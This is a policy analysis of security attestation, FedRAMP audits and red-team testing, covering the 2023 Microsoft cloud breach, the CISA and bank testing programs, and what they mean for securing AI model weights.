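"Unproven" is a fair description, since nobody had shown that the form made software safer, but the administration had cancelled the sampling that could have shown how many forms were accurate. The complaint about burden is weaker. Steve Lipner, who directs the software industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group had not found the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security program would produce most of the evidence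 anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too few of the practices in the standard it was based on. A supplier without a mature program would have found the form harder to sign honestly, which was presumably part of its purpose.

Agencies may still ask for the form. The memo tells each agency to validate its suppliers' security based on its own risk assessment, SecurityWeek reported. A large agency with skilled staff could validate security better this way than with any standard form. A small one may ask for nothing, and a supplier that sells to twenty agencies may now have to answer a separate questionnaire from each.

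### What a false statement costs

A supplier's attestation about its own security is more credible when lying can be punished. For government suppliers, the main deterrent is the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by choosing not to check. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

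In March 2025, MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. The company had left its score of 104 in the database for almost a year after the consultant arrived at −142, and corrected it only after the government served a subpoena. The consultant's assessment greatly strengthened the case, because it is hard to argue that a self-reported score is an honest mistake after an expert has told you it is wrong.

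In 2025, Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses paid $8.4 million to settle allegations of security failings on defense contracts. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 that year to settle a suit brought by two former members of the university's cybersecurity team. The government alleged, among other things, that the university had submitted a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. No court found liability in these cases. JD Supra reports that the Inspector General assisted five Justice Department investigations of this kind between 2022 and late 2023.

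Whether such sums deter lying depends on the odds of being caught. Suppose a small contractor could save the full $594,000 by lying about its security, and would pay $4.6 million if found out. Lying would save it money on average unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 13 percent. The real risk is greater, because the contractor could also lose future contracts and its executives could harm their reputations. Still, 300 government assessments over several years reach very few of the department's suppliers, so much of the deterrent must come from employees willing to report their employer.

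### The SolarWinds security statement

The False Claims Act covers claims on public money. A company that misdescribes its security to anyone other than the government is subject to a mix of other laws, and the SolarWinds case shows how uncertain these can be.

From 2017, SolarWinds told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it controlled access to its systems, enforced strong passwords and followed recognized standards. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds employees had known for years that the statement was untrue, and cited internal messages and assessments describing poor passwords and overly broad access.

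In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and Brown. He found the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts too general to mislead an investor, and rejected the SEC's attempt to treat weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls. He let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed because the statement's passages on access and passwords were specific enough to be false. In November 2025, before any trial, the SEC dropped the rest of the case and gave up the right to bring it again. It called the decision discretionary and said it did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. SolarWinds and Brown had denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the statement was true.

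SolarWinds had already agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder suit. But the SEC took almost three years after the discovery of the hack to sue and another two to drop the case, and a change of leadership at an agency can end a case that a judge has allowed to proceed. The ruling also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise about passwords can be fraudulent, while a general assurance that a company takes security seriously probably can't be. Lawyers who read it would probably prefer a phrase like Google DeepMind's "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" to a list of safeguards.

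A larger limit is that the law punishes only false statements, and a company can truthfully describe a weak defense. SolarWinds could have enforced every password rule it published on its website and still been breached by a Russian intelligence service prepared to spend months inside its network. The AI bills that called for signed statements of compliance had the same limit.

### The case for self-attestation

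Despite this record, the Pentagon never planned to abandon self-attestation, for good reasons. A company can score itself in weeks and update the score when something changes, whereas an outside assessor's certificate may be almost three years old. Self-assessment also costs little, particularly for a company with little worth stealing. Even under the full CMMC plan, Level 1 companies would have continued to assess themselves, because sending an assessor to each one would cost more than their information is worth.

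Self-attestation also covers every supplier at once. The government's assessors visited about 300 companies over several years, but the database holds scores for far more, and officials can use low scores to decide where to look first. The average score is 51, so many contractors evidently admit to gaps. The 2020 rule probably helped by setting no minimum score, since a company has less reason to hide a weakness if it loses nothing by admitting it. If only companies with perfect scores could win contracts, the scores would be less informative.

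Before 2020, a contractor with poor security could say it had misunderstood a long technical standard. Once an official has signed a specific number, there is a legal record that investigators can compare with the facts. *CMMC Updates*, from the North Carolina business center NCMBC, argues that enforcement during the pause depends more on the accuracy of these signed statements.

Some proposals would keep these advantages and add a check. In its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*, PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, suggests that small businesses upload evidence with their scores and have a named executive sign a statement specific enough to carry legal consequences. Government staff, private assessors or approved AI systems would then verify the submissions. PreVeil would gain from this scheme, but the logic is sound, because an executive who expects the evidence to be checked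 will probably read it before signing.

The argument that self-attestation can cover more suppliers than audits is strongest for the Pentagon, which has about 200,000 suppliers and 633 certified assessors. It is much weaker for the developers of the most capable AI models, who are few enough for assessors to visit every one.

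## FedRAMP authorization and the 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud

Under FedRAMP, the federal cloud program, an outside assessor examines a company, and government officials then read the evidence and decide whether agencies may rely on the company. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't include this government decision. FedRAMP is probably the closest existing model for a government security license for AI developers. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into a service that FedRAMP had authorized.

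### How an authorization works

The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud service. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*. The traditional process is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the standard it is based on.

A company starts with an impact level of Low, Moderate or High, based on how much harm would follow if someone leaked, altered or cut off access to the government data its service holds. High covers data such as sensitive law enforcement records, whose loss could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. Because the level depends on the value of the data and not on who might attack it, a service can be authorized at High without anyone deciding which intelligence agencies it should withstand.

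FedRAMP requires 156 controls at the Low level, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. It takes them from SP 800-53, a NIST catalog that is also the source of the 110 requirements for defense contractors. The controls include logins, logging, encryption, staff screening and scanning for known vulnerabilities. A company can't choose its own list, as it largely can for a SOC 2, but it fills in the details of some controls itself.

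The company then writes a security plan that defines the boundary of the system it wants to sell and explains how it meets each control inside that boundary. It also hires an assessor that FedRAMP recognizes, who inspects settings, interviews staff, scans for vulnerabilities and writes a report. The security package contains the plan, the report and a list of unresolved weaknesses with deadlines for fixing them.

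An official at a federal agency reads the package and, if willing to accept the remaining risk, signs an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's own staff also review the package and list the service on a public marketplace so that other agencies can reuse the work. Each of those agencies still signs its own authorization, but it can skip most of the examination.

After authorization, the company must keep scanning for vulnerabilities, report incidents and undergo a yearly assessment. This stage is called continuous monitoring, but FedRAMP has since criticized it for effectively requiring only periodic scans, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

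The FedRAMP process is stricter than SOC 2 because the government picks the controls and its officials see the whole authorization package. But most of the evidence still concerns whether the controls are in place. FedRAMP now describes a Rev5 certification as "a point-in-time assessment based primarily on a review of filed paperwork".

### The 20x redesign

By late 2024 the program was, in its own words, "operating in crisis". FedRAMP (2025) reported that final authorizations were taking more than a year, and that nearly 90 services were waiting while it planned to complete 50 for the year. In March 2025 it announced a replacement called 20x.

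Under 20x, a company demonstrates a set of Key Security Indicators, which describe security capabilities that a cloud service should have. It supplies much of the evidence in machine-readable form, ideally generated automatically by its systems whenever something changes. A Rev5 assessor might sample 25 accounts to see whether they require two-step login, whereas a program could check every account each day. That would remove much of the sampling problem that weakens a SOC 2. Companies can also apply to FedRAMP without first finding an agency to sponsor them.

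FedRAMP issued a single rulebook for both processes in June 2026. It now calls its own approval a certification, to distinguish it from an agency's authorization to operate. Classes B, C and D replace Low, Moderate and High, and a new Class A lets newcomers start with an existing report such as a SOC 2. Companies must report to their government customers every quarter. For serious incidents in a Class D service, they must send a first notice within 15 minutes.

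FedRAMP explains that the classes show how much information a package contains and are not a "security level". But Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as levels of security, and many buyers will probably read them the same way.

The new process is still young. In the first 20x pilot, FedRAMP received 26 complete packages and finished reviewing 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. It announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on November 2, 2026. The pilot for Class D, which covers the most sensitive data, has not started, and FedScoop reports that it is due in the first half of fiscal 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* notes that FedRAMP will stop taking Rev5 applications in June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by the end of 2028. Until then, most of the government's sensitive cloud services will have gone through the older Rev5 process.

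### The intrusion of May and June 2023

The fullest account of the breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the government convened after major incidents. The Board attributed the intrusion to a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and that several investigators tie to the Chinese government.

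The group read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts around the world. Its targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, some of them from staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

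The intruders had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's login system uses to confirm that a user has logged in. Anyone with such a key can impersonate users without their passwords. Microsoft had created this one in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It should not have worked on government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to. The group could use the key and the flaw together to open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

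The State Department noticed the breach before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium license that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its analysts had written their own alert for unusual activity, called Big Yellow Taxi. The alert had produced false alarms before, but when it went off in mid-June, the analysts investigated and called Microsoft on June 16.

Few if any of the other victims had bought that log. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on June 23, seventeen days after the intruders first got in. It could not reconstruct what had happened, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed log for customers without the premium license.

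Microsoft revoked the key and fixed the flaw within weeks. Its investigators pursued 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key but never found the answer. In September 2023 the company published a post giving a probable explanation. It soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but it corrected the post only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

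The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based these conclusions partly on a comparison with Google, Amazon and Oracle, which had built defenses against stolen keys that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt its login systems after a 2009 attack that its researchers link to the same group. All four companies sold FedRAMP-authorized cloud services to the government, so an agency could not have told from the authorization which of them had those defenses.

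Storm-0558 was a state-level attacker that the FBI and CISA rated as highly sophisticated, but several of the lapses that helped it were ordinary, such as an old key that nobody had retired.

### What the audit covered

The hackers entered a government environment called Government Community Cloud (GCC), a FedRAMP-authorized version of Microsoft's Office 365 suite, according to ProPublica. The health department's inspector general's office first authorized GCC at the Moderate level, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Office 365 Has Been Granted FedRAMP Certification*. By October 2020, GCC also had an assessor's report at the High level, as Veney (2020) of Microsoft announced in *Office 365 Government GCC is now FedRAMP High*. Such a report is one part of an authorization package and does not itself grant authorization. GCC High, a separate, more restricted product, was still under FedRAMP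 review in 2023. The personal accounts belonged to consumer services, which FedRAMP does not cover.

Two weeks after the breach became public, Senator Ron Wyden (2023) asked the government to examine why the outside audits required for FedRAMP had missed Microsoft's failures. The Board's nearest answer was that the government's rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". (A token is the digital pass that a login system issues to a user.)

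The table sorts the failures by whether an auditor should have caught them, based on a comparison with the SP 800-53 catalog. The Board did not make this classification. The judgments about the boundary are inferences because Microsoft's security plan is not public.

| Failure the Board named | Did the audited controls cover it? |
|---|---|
| The 2016 key still worked in 2023, and no system warned staff about its age | Partly. The catalog has a control on managing keys but leaves much of the detail open, and this key belonged to the consumer login system, probably outside the boundary |
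| Exchange Online accepted a consumer key for government mailboxes | Yes. The catalog requires access checks and software testing, but an assessor can confirm that a company tests its software without finding a particular bug |
| Microsoft could not recognize tokens that it had not issued | Apparently not |
| Microsoft lacked the logs to show how the group got the key | Partly. The catalog requires logging inside the boundary |
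| Customers paid extra for the log that exposed the intrusion | No. The Board asked FedRAMP to require such logs at no extra charge |
| In 2021 Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company join its corporate network with a compromised laptop | Probably not. The corporate network is separate from the government service |
| Microsoft left a mistaken public explanation uncorrected for six months | No |

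The flaw in Exchange Online was the only failure clearly within the audit's scope, and it is the kind an assessor is least likely to find. A more diligent assessor might not have changed the outcome, because most of the problems came from what the rules omitted and where the audit's boundary was drawn.

The boundary presumably followed the system's design. Under that design, a consumer key was not supposed to open government mail, so an assessor of the government service had little reason to ask how Microsoft protected its consumer keys. The attackers used a consumer key to open government mail anyway. An examiner who relied on the design would likewise miss the stray copy of the weights in RAND's example.

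FedRAMP 20x would have helped only partly. An automated check would have flagged a seven-year-old key the first day it ran, if it had been run on the consumer system. But FedRAMP's new scope rule limits an assessment to resources that can directly affect customer information, and Microsoft did not know until June 2023 that its consumer keys could affect that information.

The Board recommended that NIST add stronger protections for cloud login systems to its catalog. It asked FedRAMP to reexamine older authorizations, especially for widely used services, and to convene government experts for special reviews in high-impact cases. It also wanted CISA to check every year which of the recommended defenses each major provider had. Publishing the results, including any refusal to answer, as the Board proposed, would have given buyers information that the authorization did not.

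In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Rob Joyce, a member of the board, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its foundations. But in January 2024, months after the Chinese intrusion, the company disclosed that Russian intelligence officers had broken into its corporate email. It later found that they had also accessed some of its source code.

### How GCC High was authorized

FedRAMP officials sometimes notice what an assessor's report leaves out. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that they did so with GCC High and approved the product anyway. ProPublica based its account on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

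The Justice Department authorized GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved through the system and where it was encrypted. Microsoft said this would be too difficult, so the reviewers narrowed the request to Exchange Online. They still did not get the detail they wanted, which former reviewers say Amazon and Google routinely provided.

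According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information needed for a proper assessment either. Kratos had officially recommended the product. The firm denies that it would ever approve something it could not fully vet, and says that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams.

In October 2023 FedRAMP's acting director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. By then the staff had spent 480 hours on it over three years, or about twelve working weeks for one person. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft against FedRAMP.

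A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team got through only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". Defense contractors were using it too, because the Pentagon requires their cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft had marketed GCC High as meeting them.

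Microsoft stands by the product. Its vice president Paul Lorimer (2026), in *Built on Trust*, called the reporting flawed and said that the authorization followed "a comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". John Bergin, who handled the matter for Microsoft, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. That complaint is reasonable, though weaker if Microsoft's competitors supplied them without one. Bergin also argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should accept their answers, but this would leave the government's reviewers with almost nothing to do.

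The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP does not judge whether a service is "secure enough" and only makes sure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves. FedRAMP dates this change to late 2024, when its board told reviewers to stop "trying to eliminate all risk". The approval is hard to defend even by that narrower test, because the team had found that the gaps would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". Its best defense is that the cover report disclosed to agencies how much was unknown.

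The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, and ProPublica does not report a break-in, so none of this shows that the system is insecure. In 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the system, despite a Justice Department rule against letting foreigners do such work. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan did not mention these engineers. It says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

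### What a license for AI developers would carry over

FedRAMP already deals with AI companies as sellers of cloud services, and in September 2025 it put ChatGPT on its list of services to review first. But it exists to protect the government's data inside a vendor's product. A license meant to prevent the theft of model weights would have to protect the developer's own property, including models that no agency uses yet. It would therefore need a different boundary from FedRAMP's, one that includes every place where the weights are stored and every login system that could give someone access to them, even unintentionally. It would also have to specify the kind of attacker to defend against, perhaps using RAND's categories, because FedRAMP's impact levels do not.

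A common baseline would also work well for AI. Developers could no longer pick their own controls, and customers or regulators could compare one developer with another. But companies might treat the baseline as sufficient. Before the 2023 breach, Microsoft's main competitors had better defenses than the rules demanded, and the rules gave Microsoft no incentive to match them. FedRAMP now intends to update its rules every year, which seems like a minimum for a field that changes as fast as AI.

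The review of GCC High is also a good argument for having a government reader. An accredited firm and the Justice Department had both accepted the product before FedRAMP's staff asked a question that Microsoft could not answer to their satisfaction. But the government needs enough of these readers. ProPublica put FedRAMP's staff at roughly two dozen and its budget at $10 million, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP called hiring its biggest risk in 2025, and its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) advertised for cloud security engineers.

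An AI licensing office could spend more time on each company than FedRAMP does, because it would oversee so few. If it had 24 reviewers and six developers to oversee, it could assign four people to each developer, or about 8,000 hours a year. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High in three years. The office would, however, have to compete with the developers to hire people who understand both AI clusters and foreign intelligence services.

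FedRAMP could refuse to authorize Microsoft's GCC High, and did so once, in 2023, but agencies could adopt the product during the review. Each new user made refusal harder, so Microsoft lost little by responding slowly. A licensing office could avoid this problem with new entrants by requiring approval before any developer trains or deploys a model above some threshold. But the leading developers already have government customers, so the office would decide their first licenses under much the same pressure that FedRAMP faced over GCC High.

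The pressure is greatest when the supplier is hard to replace. *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*, from the office of Senator Ron Wyden, argues that the company's security failures have not affected its federal contracts, partly because it dominates the market. AI developers may be easier to replace, since an agency can probably switch models more easily than it can move its email, though switching becomes harder once the agency has built its own software around one model. A regulator would also find it easier to act if it had penalties milder than a ban. It could block new federal contracts until the developer provides the evidence, or let the developer keep selling its current model while withholding approval for the next one.

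## Red-team tests of defended networks

FedRAMP's reviewers judged GCC High mostly from documents, and after years of asking they still could not tell whether it was secure. Red-team testers instead attack the organization to see how far they can get.

Red-team testers start with a goal, such as copying a particular file, and choose their own route to it. They might look for a password that gets them closer to the file, rather than checking whether the password policy meets a standard, as an auditor working through a list of controls would.

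Red teams attack the live network, including its staff, old accounts and forgotten servers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing banks, notes that a conventional penetration test leaves out the people and processes around a system.

The defenders usually don't know a test is under way. A few managers, whom the EU rules call the control team, supervise it in secret and can suspend it if something breaks. The European Commission reasons that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. By contrast, a company agrees to a SOC 2 audit in advance and often spends months preparing for it.

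A red-team test examines less of a network than an audit does. Testers who get in through one unpatched server have little reason to try the others, so their report may omit weaknesses that an auditor with a checklist would have found.

### The SILENTSHIELD test of a federal agency

CISA has legal authority to test federal agencies without warning them. In 2023 its red team spent about eight months on a large, unnamed civilian agency under a program called SILENTSHIELD. The team imitated a foreign state's hackers for roughly the first five months, then helped the agency's staff improve their defenses for the last three. CISA published the results in 2024.

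The team first got in through a web server with a publicly known flaw, which the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told its few contacts at the agency, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw.

That gave the team control of one part of the network, but not of the Windows systems that most staff used. It entered those separately, after an employee fell for a phishing email. The team found a list of administrator passwords that a former employee had left on an open internal file share. Two of the passwords had not changed in over eight years. The team then took over the entire Windows network and reached the agency's most sensitive servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection. From there it crossed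 into the network of another federal organization.

The agency's security team learned of the red team's intrusion in the fifth month, when CISA told it. By then, the agency's security software had caught several of the red team's tools, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange behavior on the servers without the security team knowing. One afternoon, a bug in one of the red team's programs produced 8 gigabytes of traffic, which the agency's monitoring did not flag.

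The defenders also did not monitor the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses, which intruders can misuse, because they mistakenly believed their parent organization was doing so. A manager who attested that somebody monitored this traffic would have made a false statement in good faith.

An auditor could have found some of these problems, such as the unpatched server. Others show how a control can be present and still not keep an attacker out. The agency's identity management system, which controls logins, blocked several common ways of misusing stolen credentials. The red team got around it partly by using accounts that nobody had enrolled in it. An auditor who sampled that system's list of accounts would have missed those accounts. The agency also kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the fifth month it could have lost the records of the first break-in.

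CISA says regular assessments and audits rarely test the route into the second organization, because different bodies own the two networks and legal agreements hinder testing. Auditors of Microsoft's government cloud similarly missed the company's consumer keys.

The 8 gigabytes also matter for model weights, whose size is supposed to make theft easier to notice. At 8 gigabytes a day, an intruder could remove a terabyte in about 125 days, which is less time than CISA's team went unnoticed. An AI developer ought to watch its traffic more closely than this agency did, but the size of the weights helps expose a theft only if somebody has set a traffic limit and checks the alerts.

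CISA does not report how the agency it tested had done in earlier audits, so SILENTSHIELD isn't a direct comparison of the two methods. It is also a single case that CISA chose to publish. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes another, in which the team attacked an American critical infrastructure organization at its own request. The team took over a dashboard for industrial equipment and a server that controls logins across the network, according to the accompanying alert from CISA (2024). An organization that volunteers for such a test is probably more careful than average, which makes the result more worrying. But two cases are too few to estimate what share of organizations would fare as badly.

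The federal agency improved its security by removing more than 30 percent of its service accounts (accounts used by software rather than people), changing most of the remaining passwords, and rebuilding whole clusters of servers from scratch.

### Tests of banks in Britain and the European Union

Financial regulators have made red-team tests routine for large banks. Britain's program, CBEST, dates from 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains the process. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar method, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), and lists 20 countries that have adopted it. An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), now requires the most important financial firms to undergo such tests, and the European Commission modeled its detailed rules for them on TIBER-EU.

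| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Firms that regulators select, mainly those important to the financial system | The most important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories, and the largest payment firms, exchanges and insurers, unless the authority exempts them |
| When | When regulators ask, sometimes after an incident; a firm can also volunteer | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
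| Who supplies the threat intelligence | An accredited outside company that the firm hires | An outside company that the firm hires |
| Length of the attack phase | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Who sets the scope | The firm and the regulator together | The firm proposes it and the authority approves it |

The three-year rule comes from the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), the DORA article on testing. TLPT stands for threat-led penetration testing, the law's name for these exercises. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that the ECB issued a guide in November 2025 for the large banks it supervises. The thresholds for other firms are high. For example, a payment company must generally take part if it handled more than €150 billion of transactions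 in each of the previous two years.

Before the test, the intelligence company studies who would want to break into this particular bank and how they have worked in the past. It also gathers what an outsider could learn about the bank, such as staff names or leaked documents. It uses this research to write scenarios, each with an attacker, a motive and a target. The targets, called flags, might include the ability to alter payments. Under the EU rules, the testers must act out at least three scenarios. The test is therefore based on a named type of attacker, unlike a SOC 2 report or a FedRAMP authorization.

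EU banks can sometimes use their own employees as testers, but the largest must hire an outside team, and the intelligence must always come from an outside company. The ECB warns that internal testers already know what the bank can detect, which a real intruder would have to find out.

After a TIBER-EU test, the supervising authority signs an attestation confirming only that the bank carried out the test properly. A bank whose testers captured every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose testers captured none, so a bank could not use the attestation to show that its defences are strong. But because the test has no pass or fail result, banks have less reason to arrange an easy one.

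### What the British tests keep finding

The Bank of England's latest annual findings, the *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), cover 13 assessments. The testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment. The count excludes failed tactics, so it doesn't show how often the banks' defenses held.

The weaknesses are mostly ordinary. Firms had unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords, and passwords stored in spreadsheets or on open file shares. They gave some staff and service accounts more access than they needed, and did not separate critical systems from the rest of the network. Monitoring often missed the early stages of an attack. Some help desks barely checked who was calling, so an impostor could obtain someone else's login.

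CISA's team found many of the same faults at the federal agency. They also appear to persist in banking, since in their 2024 guide the regulators had already concluded from earlier tests that firms need better basic security. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that these gaps remain even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions. Auditors visit such firms constantly, so a lack of audits probably doesn't explain the gaps.

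The firms also rated their threat intelligence, meaning how well they collect and use information about attackers. On average, they scored themselves above their targets in every area. A firm can be good at studying attackers and still have weak passwords, so these scores don't contradict the test results. But a reader who saw only the self-assessment would have had a much more favorable view of the firms' security.

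### What testers can't do

CISA and the bank regulators both aim to imitate state hackers, but their tests are much weaker than real state operations. The EU rules require at least three testers for at least 12 weeks, or at least 36 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 category, a standard operation by a leading state service, involves 100 people working for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks. Many banks presumably exceed the minimum, but even ten testers working for 14 weeks would supply less than 3 percent of that effort. A test of that size is closer to RAND's OC3, the level of a criminal syndicate.

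Budget also limits how often the tests happen and how long the attack phase lasts. The ECB gives cost and the resources required as the reason for its norm of one test every three years, and a bank can replace much of its network in that time. The Bank of England's guide notes that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't face some of the constraints that hired companies do.

Some of these constraints are legal and ethical. The ECB tells banks to forbid testers from bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, and from deliberately interrupting critical services. A foreign intelligence service isn't bound by these rules. Testers can partly compensate by starting with an ordinary employee's access, as though someone had already recruited that employee. British tests must at least consider such an insider scenario. Starting with this access shows how much a corrupt employee could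 reach, but not how hard it would be to corrupt one. Knowing what the employee could reach is probably more useful to an AI developer, because a company with hundreds of engineers should assume that a determined state could recruit one of them.

State services also collect zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't patched. The Bank of England lists zero-day attacks among the marks of highly capable attackers. A commercial testing company has much less reason to stockpile zero-days, and using one on a client would risk exposing it. CISA's team didn't need one to get into the federal agency. A company that has patched every known flaw could therefore do well in a test and still be vulnerable to an attacker with a zero-day.

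The rules partly make up for these limits by letting the control team help. If the testers run out of time at some barrier, the control team can give them what the ECB calls a "leg-up", such as a login or access to an internal system, and the test continues from there. The ECB argues that an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained the same thing. This is a sensible way to find out what lies behind the first barrier, but testers who reach a flag after three leg-ups have shown that the inner defenses are weak, not whether an outsider could get that far. The testers must record each leg-up in their report, but anyone who sees only a summary may miss this distinction.

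The client also helps decide what the testers may attack. In the EU, the bank picks the critical functions to test and its board approves the list, although the supervising authority can reject it. British regulators evidently expect some clients to abuse this influence. Their guide tells testing companies to report any firm that leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope, warns its defenders about the test or presses for a more favourable report.

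The client's wording of the goal also affects what a test can find. A test whose goal was to break into the main weight server would miss the stray copy of the weights in RAND's example. If the goal were to obtain the weights by any permitted route, a good team might find the stray copy and take it. TIBER-EU comes close to this approach, because testers may use the bank's whole network as a way in even though the flags lie in the agreed systems. An AI developer that wanted an informative test would do the same.

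### What a failed attack shows

Testers who break in prove that the organization had a weakness, but a failed attempt does not rule one out, because a different team, more time or different rules might have led to a break-in.

In the SILENTSHIELD test, the team took over the first part of the agency's network but could not cross into the Windows systems because it had no working login for them. It later obtained Windows logins through the deceptive email and crossed without anyone noticing. If the test had ended before then, the agency might have concluded that the barrier between the two parts was sound. CISA thought that a patient attacker could probably have crossed from the first foothold too, given more time or logins stolen elsewhere.

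Success at catching testers can mislead in the same way. Over years of catching their own internal red team, the agency's defenders had learned to recognize that team's methods, but CISA's unfamiliar methods evaded nearly all of their detection. British regulators now press firms to hire a different testing company for each test, and will ask those that don't to explain why.

A failed attack is some evidence that a network is secure, but how much depends on who attempted it and under what conditions. If an experienced team starts with an engineer's login and cannot reach the weights in six months, the developer learns more than it would from a failed two-week attempt by outsiders. Even then, it learns little about whether it could stop a state that can keep trying. To judge an AI developer's report that testers could not reach its weights, readers therefore need to know how long the team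 had, what it was allowed to attack and how much help it received.

Testers who break in may have found only one of many routes into the network, but the developer can close that route and announce that it has fixed every finding. The Bank of England advises firms to look for underlying causes and to check afterward that the repairs reduced the risk. For a bank whose testers found an administrator's password in a spreadsheet, this would mean finding out why staff keep passwords in spreadsheets, as well as deleting the file.

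### AI-run tests

By late 2026 AI agents could carry out long software tasks with little supervision, which loosens the limits on time and staff. A company could in principle have agents probe its network every week instead of waiting three years for a human team, and would learn much sooner if someone had left a password on a shared drive. Many agents can also work at once, so a failed attack could involve far more work than three people can do in 12 weeks.

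Attackers can use the same agents. The Bank of England counts AI-driven automation among the techniques of highly capable attackers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in the same publication that AI has made phishing easier. A good result from 2025, when the attackers were mostly people, may therefore not show how well a network would hold up now. The EU's testing rules, which date from February 2025, set minimum years of experience for the human testers but don't specify how much AI the team should use.

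AI agents don't remove the other limits. A lawful tester's agent can't bribe an engineer either, and it has to stay within the scope the client agreed to, which may even be narrower than a human team's. The bank rules depend on managers to halt a test before it damages a live system, and those managers would have less time to react to a thousand agents than to three people who report to them every week.

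## Why a passed audit does not show resistance to a state attacker

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told company boards that "it is not enough to have controls" and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Most audits establish control presence, meaning that safeguards exist and operated as described. The argument that they cannot establish resistance to a state has five premises:

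1. Auditors examine samples of the controls on a list.
2. An attacker needs only one route to the weights, and it may run through something unlisted or out of scope.
3. Safeguards that each work can fail in combination.
4. States have unknown software flaws, recruited insiders and access to suppliers, which no auditor can sample.
5. A successful theft may leave no trace, so a clean record can't make up for what the audit missed.

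All five are largely true, but people who make this argument tend to exaggerate how easily a single mistake gives away the weights.

### Listed controls and unlisted routes

An audit covers only the listed controls on the listed systems, which is a bigger problem than sampling. This would still be true if a company had software check every account every day, as FedRAMP's new process encourages.

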